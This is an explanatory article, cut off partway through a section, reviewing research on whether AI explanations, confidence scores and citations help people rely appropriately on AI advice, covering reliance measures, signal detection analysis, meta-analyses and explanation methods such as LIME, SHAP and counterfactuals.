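# Do explanations, confidence scores and citations help people tell right AI answers from wrong ones?

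## What does it mean to rely on an AI appropriately, and how is it measured?

People increasingly make decisions with advice from artificial intelligence (AI). A dermatologist examines a mole that software has classified as benign, a loan officer sees a recommendation next to an application, and a chatbot user decides whether to believe an answer. These systems are often right and sometimes wrong, and people can seldom tell which from the answer alone. Developers therefore add reasons, highlighted parts of the input, confidence scores and sources. Many experiments have tested whether these additions help people separate right answers from wrong ones, or only lead them to accept more answers, both right and wrong.

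Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting right advice is called underreliance. A person who judges advice well enough may reach complementary performance, where the person and the AI together make better decisions than either does alone. Someone who accepts all of the AI's advice can only be as accurate as the AI.

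### What people see besides the answer

A feature attribution scores or highlights the parts of the input that influenced the AI's output. On an X-ray, it may be a coloured patch over one region, and in a hotel review, it may be shading on the words that pushed a classifier towards "fake". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, half of which used this type of explanation.

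Example-based explanations show the user similar cases whose right answers are known. A user who doubts that a bird in a photograph is a sparrow can compare the photograph with labelled pictures of sparrows.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the output. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan would have got it with 5,000 euros more income. The user learns what the decision depended on and how close the case was to a different outcome.

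A rationale is the set of reasons that a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, gives in plain language for its answer. It reads like a colleague's argument, but it is not guaranteed to be faithful, that is, to reflect what actually produced the output.

A confidence score is a stated probability that the answer is right, such as 80%. The score is useful only to the extent that it is well calibrated, meaning that answers given a score of 80% are right 80% of the time. Some designers use words or colours instead of a number.

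Citations let readers check an answer against sources outside the AI, but checking takes time and effort.

### The standard experiment

Participants work through a series of cases for which the researchers know the right answers. The AI's advice is right in some cases and wrong in others. To test a display, such as a confidence score, the researchers randomly assign each participant to see the advice with or without it.

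Most experiments use a sequential design, in which participants decide, see the AI's advice, and decide again. This procedure comes from older psychological research on how people use advice from other people. In a concurrent design, participants see the advice from the start and decide once. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off between the two. The sequential design shows whether the advice changed anyone's mind, but participants may cling to their first answer, and in many real workplaces people don't make a decision before seeing the AI's output. In Raees and Papangelis's review of 22 studies, 20 used the sequential design and four used the concurrent one, with some using both. Twenty studies relied on laypeople or online crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI instead of running a real one. The typical result therefore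 describes non-experts doing an unfamiliar task with little at stake.

Each decision has one of four outcomes:

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct decision | Wrong decision (underreliance) |
| **AI is wrong** | Wrong decision (overreliance) | Correct decision |

The table covers only choices between two options, where rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. With more options, or with free text, a person can notice the AI's error and still give a wrong answer.

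These terms usually have the case-by-case meanings given in the table, but some authors use them differently. Some reserve "appropriate reliance" for when a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. Others apply it to any correct final decision. Schoeffer and colleagues use "overreliance" when the overall share of advice people accept exceeds the AI's accuracy.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

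Comparing how many correct decisions people make with and without a display measures two things at once, how well they separate right AI answers from wrong ones (discrimination) and how readily they accept AI answers in general (the acceptance threshold).

Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates how well a user can tell right AI answers from wrong ones from how readily the user accepts answers in general. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who have to catch inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The theory assumes that each answer seems more or less plausible to the user. Right answers seem more plausible on average, but the two groups overlap, like two bell curves set partly on top of each other. The user accepts answers above a certain level of plausibility, called the acceptance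 threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the curves, in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, right and wrong answers look alike to the user.

Researchers calculate both quantities from two rates. The hit rate is the share of right answers that the person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that the person accepts. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give the standard formulas:

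d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes about 0.84. The acceptance threshold, c, is negative for a person who accepts readily and positive for one who tends to reject.

A hypothetical example shows why the separation matters. An AI is right in 70 of 100 cases with two options each. A user judges its answers first without explanations and then with them.

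| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 70 | 56 (80%) | 65 (93%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | 15 (50%) | 22 (73%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 15 | 8 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 71 | 73 |
| d′ | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| c | −0.42 | −1.04 |

Accuracy rises by two points, but the user is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The user's threshold for accepting an answer has dropped, so they accept 87 answers instead of 71. Most of the extra acceptances are right because most of the AI's answers are right, but the number of errors the user catches falls by almost half. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would count the explanation as a small success.

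The gain also depends on how accurate the AI is. If the AI is right in only 50 of 100 cases and the user's rates stay the same, the user without the explanation accepts 40 right answers and catches 25 wrong ones, for a total of 65 correct decisions. With the explanation, the user accepts about 46 right answers and catches about 13 wrong ones, for a total of roughly 60. The same change in behaviour that previously added two correct decisions now removes five. The break-even point is an AI accuracy of about 64%.

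Whether the explanation helps also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the original case, the explanation leads the user to accept nine more right answers and seven more wrong ones, so accuracy rises. But the user is worse off if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. In medicine or aviation, that ratio could easily be far higher.

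A similar pattern appeared in a real experiment. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1 that was right in 75% of cases. One group saw only the overall verdict. The other also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with written reasons for each. Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second, both lower than the AI would have achieved alone. The second group followed more of the right advice (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). These rates give a d′ of about 0.31 for the first group and 0.38 for the second, so most of the difference between the groups lies in their threshold for accepting advice. If the AI had been right half the time, the same rates would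 have produced 55.8% and 56.4% correct decisions, almost no gain. The drop in overrides is less certain than the rise in acceptance, because only a quarter of the cases had wrong advice and the differences in those cases were not statistically significant.

A lower threshold for accepting AI advice can improve people's decisions. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions people made with AI advice. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, barely better than chance, so people would have done much better just by accepting more of its advice. In another, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative and were slightly more accurate than the AI (88% against 84%). Their threshold was already close to neutral, and only better discrimination between right and wrong advice could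 have helped them much.

Schoeffer and colleagues prove that people who cannot tell right advice from wrong will on average never be more accurate than an AI that is better than chance, however much of its advice they accept. They also show that the share of advice people accept is a poor guide to their accuracy. Suppose an AI makes ten recommendations, seven of them right, and a person accepts seven. The person's accuracy is 100% if those are the seven right ones, 58% on average if the person chooses the seven at random, and 40% if the person accepts all three wrong ones and rejects three right ones.

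When d′ is calculated on all cases together, it partly reflects what people know without the AI. A person who ignores the AI but gets 70% of two-option cases right will agree with 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.05, higher than in the invented example. Comparing groups with and without a display partly solves this problem, because both groups bring similar knowledge to the task. To see how people use the advice, researchers need to know what each person would have decided without it.

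### The measures in use

Accuracy remains the most common measure, reported in 16 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Eight reported an agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. In the invented example this rate rises from 71% to 87%, but it doesn't show how many of the added agreements were errors. It also includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer without the AI.

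The switch rate, also reported in eight studies, removes those coincidences by counting only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. It is the share of those cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer. It still doesn't distinguish a switch to a right answer from a switch to a wrong one.

For numerical estimates researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance there was to move:

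weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who values a car at 10,000 euros, sees an AI estimate of 14,000 and settles on 11,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. This measure is finer than a yes-or-no record of whether the person followed the advice, but it doesn't reflect whether 14,000 was a good estimate, and it is undefined when the first estimate and the advice are the same.

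Rates of overreliance and underreliance take correctness into account, but their definitions vary. Some researchers measure overreliance as the share of wrong advice that people accepted. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides the number of switches from a right answer to a wrong one by all initial disagreements, including those in which the AI was right. This second rate can change with the AI's accuracy even if people behave exactly as before, so comparing figures across studies is risky.

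Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a two-part measure that ten of the 22 studies have since adopted at least in part. It requires a sequential design and sets aside every case in which the person's first answer already matched the advice, because nobody can tell in such a case whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. From the remaining cases they calculate two rates:

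- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. A person who always defers to the AI scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and a person who never defers scores the reverse. A display that only makes people more willing to accept the AI's advice tends to raise RAIR and lower RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a similar pattern, in which explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with feature attributions and lowered RSR compared with no explanation.

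Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 199 people, each of whom judged 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The adviser was a simple statistical classifier, much weaker than current language models, and the researchers chose the reviews so that exactly half of its advice was wrong. Some participants saw only the classifier's verdict, while others also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted by weight. RAIR was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a borderline significant difference. RSR was 71.9% without it and 69.5% with it, no detectable change. The researchers concluded that the highlighting had reduced underreliance without simply making people more compliant, though neither group achieved complementary performance.

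They also took the RSR of 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but this is doubtful. Participants switched to wrong advice 28% of the time and to right advice 30% of the time. They resisted both almost equally, so the high RSR mostly reflects a general reluctance to change their answers. The two rates have to be read together, and signal detection theory can combine them by treating RAIR as the hit rate among disagreements and 1 − RSR as the false alarm rate. This gives a d′ of about 0.04 without the highlighting and 0.23 with it, which suggests some improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, from almost none.

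The ten datasets of Berger and colleagues show a similar reluctance on a larger scale. When people disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer in 80%. So they could tell right AI answers from wrong ones to some extent, but they mostly kept their own answers, even though the AI was right in most disagreements.

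The two-part measure leaves out cases in which the person and the AI initially make the same mistake, where a citation or a low confidence score could help a lot by prompting a second look. It can also rest on small counts. With 16 reviews per person, half with right advice, and first answers that were correct about 55% of the time, each participant's RAIR was based on only about four cases. The measure also needs a clear right answer, and much of what people now ask language models doesn't have one.

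Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to defining appropriate reliance by how each decision turned out. Under that definition, a user who follows an adviser with an excellent record has relied too much whenever the adviser happens to be wrong, even if following the advice was sensible beforehand. The definition can also lead to contradictory diagnoses. In several experiments, people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they accepted too little advice, yet the case-by-case count attributed most of the loss to wrong advice they had accepted. Guo and colleagues instead measure two losses against an ideal Bayesian decision-maker: one from accepting too much or too little advice overall, and one from accepting advice in the wrong cases. The four outcomes can still be useful, but this objection is a reason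 not to treat every accepted error as a lapse of judgment.

### Trust is not reliance

Many studies also ask participants how much they trust the AI. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour that an experimenter can observe, and a person can show one without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Someone who generally trusts an adviser may also reject a particular recommendation. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence all affect reliance, and Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

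In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was 4.45 on a seven-point scale without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, while the rate of switching to right advice differed by nine percentage points. A trust questionnaire alone would have missed that effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. How often people follow recommendations is also only a measure of agreement, whether the advice is right or wrong. Ratings of trust, or of how well people understand the system, could count as evidence of appropriate reliance only if they tracked the difference between right and wrong advice.

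## Why were explanations expected to help, and do they make decisions more accurate?

People wanted computer advisers to explain their advice long before experiments tested whether explanations help. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that identified bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. It used several hundred if-then rules that the researchers had drawn up with medical experts. A doctor could type "why" to see the rule behind a question MYCIN asked about a patient, or "how" to see which rules had led to a conclusion. The researchers believed that doctors would not accept advice from a program they could not question.

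These answers were faithful, because the program printed the rules it had used, but they often failed to justify the advice. William Clancey, who tried to turn MYCIN into a teaching program for medical students, showed in 1983 that many rules left out the medical reasons behind them. One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth and discolours the teeth, but the rule didn't include this reason, so MYCIN could only repeat the rule. A doctor would need to know the reason to decide whether treating a life-threatening infection matters more than avoiding stained teeth.

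William Swartout found the same problem in a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. Its programmers knew why each step made medical sense but put only the steps into the code. Swartout's system, XPLAIN (1983), generated the advice program from a store of medical knowledge and recorded how it did this, so it could show the reason for a step as well as the step itself.

The question came up again in the 2010s with neural networks, which contain millions of learned numbers and no readable rules. Researchers developed methods that approximate such a model using only its inputs and outputs. One of the best known, LIME (2016), removes some words from a text, records how the model's output changes, and repeats this many times. It then fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight, and highlights the words with the largest weights. The formula only approximates how the model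 behaves on versions of that one text, so the highlighted words may not be the ones the model relied on.

In 2017 the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started a large programme on "explainable AI". *Explain To Decide* (Rogha, 2023) quotes DARPA's definition, which covers systems that give users their reasons, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. The hope was that a wrong answer would come with a bad reason and that the user would notice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) mentions an encouraging case from medicine, in which experts inspected a readable model of pneumonia risk. They saw that it treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk of death, so they suspected a misleading pattern in the data. But those experts were examining a whole model, and someone who sees the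 reasons for only one answer has much less information.

Some researchers objected that their field was assuming these benefits. In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed three levels of evidence. The strongest kind of test has people do the real task with the explanations. An easier kind uses a simplified task, and the easiest involves no people and scores the explanation by a formal measure, such as the length of its rules. In a 2019 survey of the social sciences, Tim Miller criticised researchers for relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and urged them to draw on psychological research on how people explain things to each other.

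### Early experiments rewarded acceptance

When researchers tested explanations on people, they mostly measured whether people understood the explanations, liked them and trusted the AI more, according to *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020). A rise in trust looked like a success, even if people also trusted wrong answers more.

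Other experiments measured accuracy and found that it rose with explanations. Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight of these and noticed that in every one the AI was more accurate alone than with a person making the final decision. Three examples show the pattern:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
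| Guessing whether someone has a high income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutritional content of a meal | 46% | 75% | 74% |

The AI was more accurate than the people, so they could make more accurate decisions just by accepting more of its advice. The results therefore could not show whether explanations helped anyone recognise a wrong answer.

### An AI about as accurate as its users

Bansal and colleagues designed an experiment to remove this advantage. They recruited 1,626 people online. One group judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, another did the same with 50 book reviews, and a third answered 20 four-option questions from a law school admission test. The advice came from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model far weaker than today's. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65%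 of the law questions, while people in pilot tests had scored 85% to 87% on the reviews and 67% on the law questions.

Matching the accuracies matters because a person then gains nothing on average by simply becoming more willing to switch to the AI's answer. On a two-option task, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, and if both are right 84% of the time overall, each is right in half of the disagreements. The researchers also paid a bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, which nobody could earn by copying an AI that scored 84%.

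Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. The simplest kind highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer. A two-sided version also highlighted those that supported the other answer. An "adaptive" version showed one side when the AI was confident and both sides when it was not. To check whether poor explanations were the problem, the researchers also tested adaptive explanations for which a person had picked out the relevant phrases. For the law questions, where no automatic method worked, one of the researchers wrote short arguments with the help of a test-preparation book.

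Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, list the approximate average accuracy of each group, which had about 100 people in most cases:

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 82% | 87.5% | 58% |
| AI's answer and confidence | 89% | 90.5% | 69.5% |
| Plus support for the AI's answer | 88% | 92% | 68.5% |
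| Plus support for two answers | 87.5% | 91% | 68% |
| Plus adaptive explanation by the AI | 88% | 92% | – |
| Plus adaptive explanation by a person | 89.5% | 91% | 70% |

Every group that had advice outperformed both the AI and the people working alone, a result called complementary performance. But no type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing only the AI's answer and confidence score. On the law questions, people and the AI were less evenly matched than planned, with people working alone scoring 58% and the AI 65%. This gap favored accepting the AI's advice, yet explanations still added no measurable benefit.

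Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, an effect the averages did not show. When the AI was right, people who saw support for its answer did better than those who saw only the confidence score, but when it was wrong, they did worse on the beer reviews and the law questions.

Such changes can leave accuracy the same. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on 8. If a person accepts one more right answer and one more wrong one, their score does not change, but their acceptance rate rises by 12.5 percentage points for wrong advice and by only about 2 for right advice.

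One reason for the pattern is that the explanations supported whatever answer the AI had given. A mixed review contains favourable phrases even if its overall verdict is negative, and highlighting them makes "positive" look like a reasonable answer. In one example, a reader could stop at a highlighted opening sentence and miss the negative ending. For the law questions, the arguments for right and wrong options were deliberately similar in tone and length, so readers could not use style to tell them apart. Bansal and colleagues also point to older psychological research in which people who heard an explanation for a claim became more inclined to agree with it, even when it was wrong.

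Few participants used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. In written comments about the review tasks, 17% of those who mentioned using the explanations said they used them this way. About 30% said the highlighting helped them read faster. On the law questions, where checking an argument takes more effort, only 2% reported using the explanations as a check.

The book reviews were an exception, as support for the AI's answer raised accuracy by about 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on books were ones that people working alone rarely made, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and stopped relying on it. In their comments, 30% of participants who judged books said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered law questions.

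The adaptive version came closest to changing people's reliance on the AI in the right direction. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure and showed them both sides. But on the 25 reviews where its confidence was lowest, the AI was right 18 times and wrong 7. Being more suspicious of the AI in general was not enough, because people still had to work out which 7 answers were wrong.

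Participants liked some explanations more than the resulting accuracy justified. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the human-made adaptive explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups were almost equally accurate.

### An experiment with no rise in acceptance

Alufaisan and colleagues had also found that explanations brought no gain in accuracy, but they saw no sign that explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's advice. Their 300 participants each judged 50 people from short descriptions. Half predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, a task on which the AI was right about 69% of the time. The other half predicted whether people's incomes were above a threshold, and there the AI was right about 84% of the time. In each task, some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's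 prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation.

The explanation was an "anchor", a short rule listing the facts that were enough to produce the prediction. For example, the rule might be that the AI predicts reoffending for anyone of a certain age with a certain number of previous offences, almost regardless of other details. Users can learn from such a rule that the AI would treat similar people the same way, but not how often it is right about them.

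On the income task, average accuracy was 64% without advice, 70% with the AI's prediction, and 73% with both the prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. On the reoffending task, the averages were about 64%, 64% and 60%, with no significant differences. People followed right advice more often than wrong advice, which shows they could tell them apart to some extent, but explanations had no detectable effect on how often they followed either kind.

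This result may differ from Bansal and colleagues' because a rule about age and previous offences is less persuasive than highlighted words or a written argument. Many participants may also have paid little attention to the AI. Of the 200 who received its advice, 80 described a strategy based on the data without mentioning the AI, and only 16 said they had mainly followed it. The experiment could also have missed a modest rise in acceptance, because each group had only 50 people and the researchers had planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects.

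The income task also shows how easily an experiment can overstate the benefit of explanations. People who saw the AI's predictions and explanations were nine points more accurate than people working alone, a highly significant difference. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the group that saw only the predictions, they could have wrongly concluded that the explanations had helped.

### What the pooled experiments show

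A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many experiments. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, it usually expresses each result as a standardised difference. This is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores between people. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues covered nine articles. People who had an AI's answers and explanations did better than people working alone, with an effect size of 0.59. Compared with people who had only the AI's answers, the effect size was only 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). The researchers could not include Bansal and colleagues' experiment in this second comparison because they counted confidence scores as explanations, and all the AI advice in that experiment came with a confidence score.

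*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled results from 27 articles. People performed better with AI advice and explanations than with no support, with an effect of 0.52 (interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants). Adding explanations to AI advice improved performance by 0.09 (interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants), so most of the benefit came from the AI's answers.

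A difference of 0.09 is statistically significant but hard to notice in practice. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task, the scores of people who saw the AI's confidence typically varied by about five points, so the difference would amount to one more correct decision in roughly 200. In Alufaisan and colleagues' income task, where scores varied more, it would be about one in 100. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person with explanations would be more accurate than a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time. An experiment would need around 1,900 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Most experiments have had 100 or fewer per group, so their conflicting results are unsurprising.

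The overall gain of 0.09 may be too high, because gains were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias. Haag rated each study's risk by looking at problems such as unclear random assignment, participants excluded after the experiment had begun, and selective reporting. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk. The gain in the low-risk studies was not statistically significant, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.14. Leaving out only the high-risk studies reduced the overall gain to 0.07, which was also not significant.

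The results varied more than chance would produce. Haag estimates that real differences between studies account for about 86% of the variation in the comparison with no support and 50% in the comparison with AI advice alone. In the second comparison, much of the variation due to real differences came from five unusual results out of 68. Without them, the share due to real differences fell to 15% and the average gain was 0.10. A small gain in overall accuracy seems fairly typical of these experiments, though a few found large gains or losses.

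Haag also compared three kinds of explanation. Each figure is the gain over AI advice alone:

| Explanation | Standardised difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Of feature attribution, examples and counterfactuals, only feature attribution had a significant effect when each was considered separately. A direct test found no significant difference between the three, and their intervals overlap widely, so this does not show that feature attribution works better. The estimates for examples and counterfactuals are so imprecise that either could be somewhat better or worse than feature attribution. Haag suggests that an explanation's effect depends on how well it suits the task, which an average across tasks cannot show.

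The analysis covers only classification tasks, in which people choose between fixed options, and not tasks such as estimating a price. It measures accuracy, but not time saved or what people learn for later cases. Its comparison group mixes AI advice with and without a confidence score. Too few studies reported the AI's accuracy for Haag to test whether it affected the results.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23. The loss was 0.25 when the AI gave an explanation and 0.21 when it didn't, and 0.12 with a confidence score and 0.29 without one. Neither difference was significant. These comparisons are mostly between experiments that also differed in their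 tasks and participants, so they are weaker evidence about cause than Haag's comparison of groups within the same experiments.

The result did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were more accurate, combining the two gained 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was more accurate, combining them lost 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one study that found both outcomes. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI. They suggest that other researchers put less effort into studying explanations and confidence scores, and more into studying how people and AI divide the work.

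### Opposite effects behind a small average

An average effect near zero could mean that explanations do very little, or that they change people's decisions in ways that cancel out. The meta-analyses of accuracy cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Effects in opposite directions can cancel out when averaged across tasks. In their meta-analysis, Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the rule-based explanations tested by Alufaisan and colleagues had an effect of 0.28 on the income task and −0.55 on the reoffending task, although neither difference was significant in the original tests. From all the studies in the meta-analysis, Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new setting could lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74. The average effect across settings is therefore a poor guide to any particular use.

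Explanations can also help people when the AI is right and mislead them when it is wrong, leaving overall accuracy about the same, as happened with the beer reviews. Newer experiments with explanations written by language models show the same risk. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and that this difference was clearest when they saw the prediction without an explanation. Explanations made them rely on the AI more, but much of the increase came from cases where it was wrong, and accuracy hardly changed. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs confirmation.

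Confidence can rise even when accuracy does not. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence increased. The experiment had only about 27 participants, judging by its test statistics.

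Explanations may both prevent and cause mistakes in the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, and showed some of them which features had influenced its output. People who found the AI more transparent were less likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also considered the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more of these mistakes. The researchers measured these attitudes rather than assigning them at random, so the experiment cannot prove that they caused the mistakes.

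A gain in accuracy can be as ambiguous as no change. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, adding written reasons raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points when people saw one overall verdict, and by 3.8 points when they saw separate verdicts for the photographs and the specifications. This may have happened because people accepted more of the advice, most of which was right. The reasons' effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the researchers warn against concluding that people got better at telling the two apart.

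## Do some kinds of explanation help more than others?

Haag's pooled analysis found no reliable difference in accuracy between feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals. But these explanations give people different information, and a user has to reason differently with each to catch a mistake.

### One refused loan, several explanations

In an invented example, a loan applicant earns 2,400 dollars a month, has a good credit score and wants to borrow 20,000 dollars. An AI estimates a 56% chance that the applicant will repay. The lender requires 65%, so the AI recommends refusal. The recommendation is wrong, because the applicant has been working half-time and goes back to full-time work next month.

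LIME, the method that highlights influential words in a text, also works on tables of numbers. For the loan, it varies details such as the income and the loan amount instead of removing words, and it gives the most weight to the versions closest to the real application. For applications much like this one, the resulting formula might add 1.5 points to the estimate for each extra 100 dollars of monthly income and subtract 1 point for each extra 1,000 dollars borrowed.

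SHAP, another widely used method, divides the gap between this estimate and the AI's average estimate among the inputs. It uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among the players. Say the average estimate for all applicants is 80%. SHAP starts there, adds the applicant's details one at a time, and records how far each one moves the estimate. (For details it has not yet added, it fills in values from other applicants and averages the results.) The order matters, because a low income and a large loan are worse together than the sum of their separate effects:

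| | Income | Loan amount | Credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income added before loan amount | −10 | −20 | +6 |
| Loan amount added before income | −22 | −8 | +6 |
| Average over all orders | −16 | −14 | +6 |

Three details can come in six orders, and income comes before loan amount in half of them. The credit score adds 6 points in every order. SHAP reports each detail's average effect across the six orders. Added to 80, these averages give the AI's estimate: 80 − 16 − 14 + 6 = 56.

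A loan officer who sees these numbers learns that income counted heavily against the applicant. To catch the mistake, the officer must also know that 2,400 dollars understates what the applicant will soon earn. The −16 would look just as reasonable for someone whose income was going to stay low. The numbers also don't show that 12 of the 30 points lost come from the combination of a low income and a large loan.

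A feature attribution for an image is called a saliency map. Grad-CAM, a common method, uses the values in one of the network's last layers to calculate which regions contributed most to the AI's score for its chosen label. Another method, extremal perturbation, searches for the small set of pixels that gives the AI the highest confidence in that label. The user has to decide whether the marked region justifies the label.

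A program finds the nearest examples by measuring the distance between the new case and each past one. For images, it usually compares the network's internal representations instead of the raw pixels. For the loan, it might find two past applicants with similar incomes and debts. If the AI predicted that both would default but they repaid, the officer has a reason to doubt the new refusal, even without knowing how much income should count. But the officer needs to see the AI's earlier predictions and the true outcomes, and must judge whether the cases are similar enough.

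A prototype is a typical member of a category, such as a typical defaulted loan, and doesn't have to resemble the new case. A user can spot an error when the case looks nothing like the prototype of the category the AI chose.

A program produces a counterfactual explanation by changing the application and rerunning the AI to find the smallest change that flips the recommendation. Here it might report that the AI would have recommended the loan at an income of 3,000 dollars. An officer who knows that the applicant will soon earn more than that can see that the refusal no longer makes sense. Without this knowledge, the officer can't tell whether 3,000 dollars is a sensible cut-off.

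*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) draws on another group's theoretical paper, which distinguishes how a model decides from how someone ought to decide. According to that paper, the usual feature attributions show only how the model decides. Users have to compare this with their own knowledge of the task, which people seeking advice often lack.

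### Highlighted words

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether highlighting has to be meaningful to affect people's judgments. Groups of 80 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with each person seeing 20. The AI was a simple word-counting classifier that was right 87% of the time. People were right 51% of the time on their own, 62% when shown the AI's answer, 70% when shown its answer and two similar reviews, and 72.5% when shown its answer with the ten most influential words shaded.

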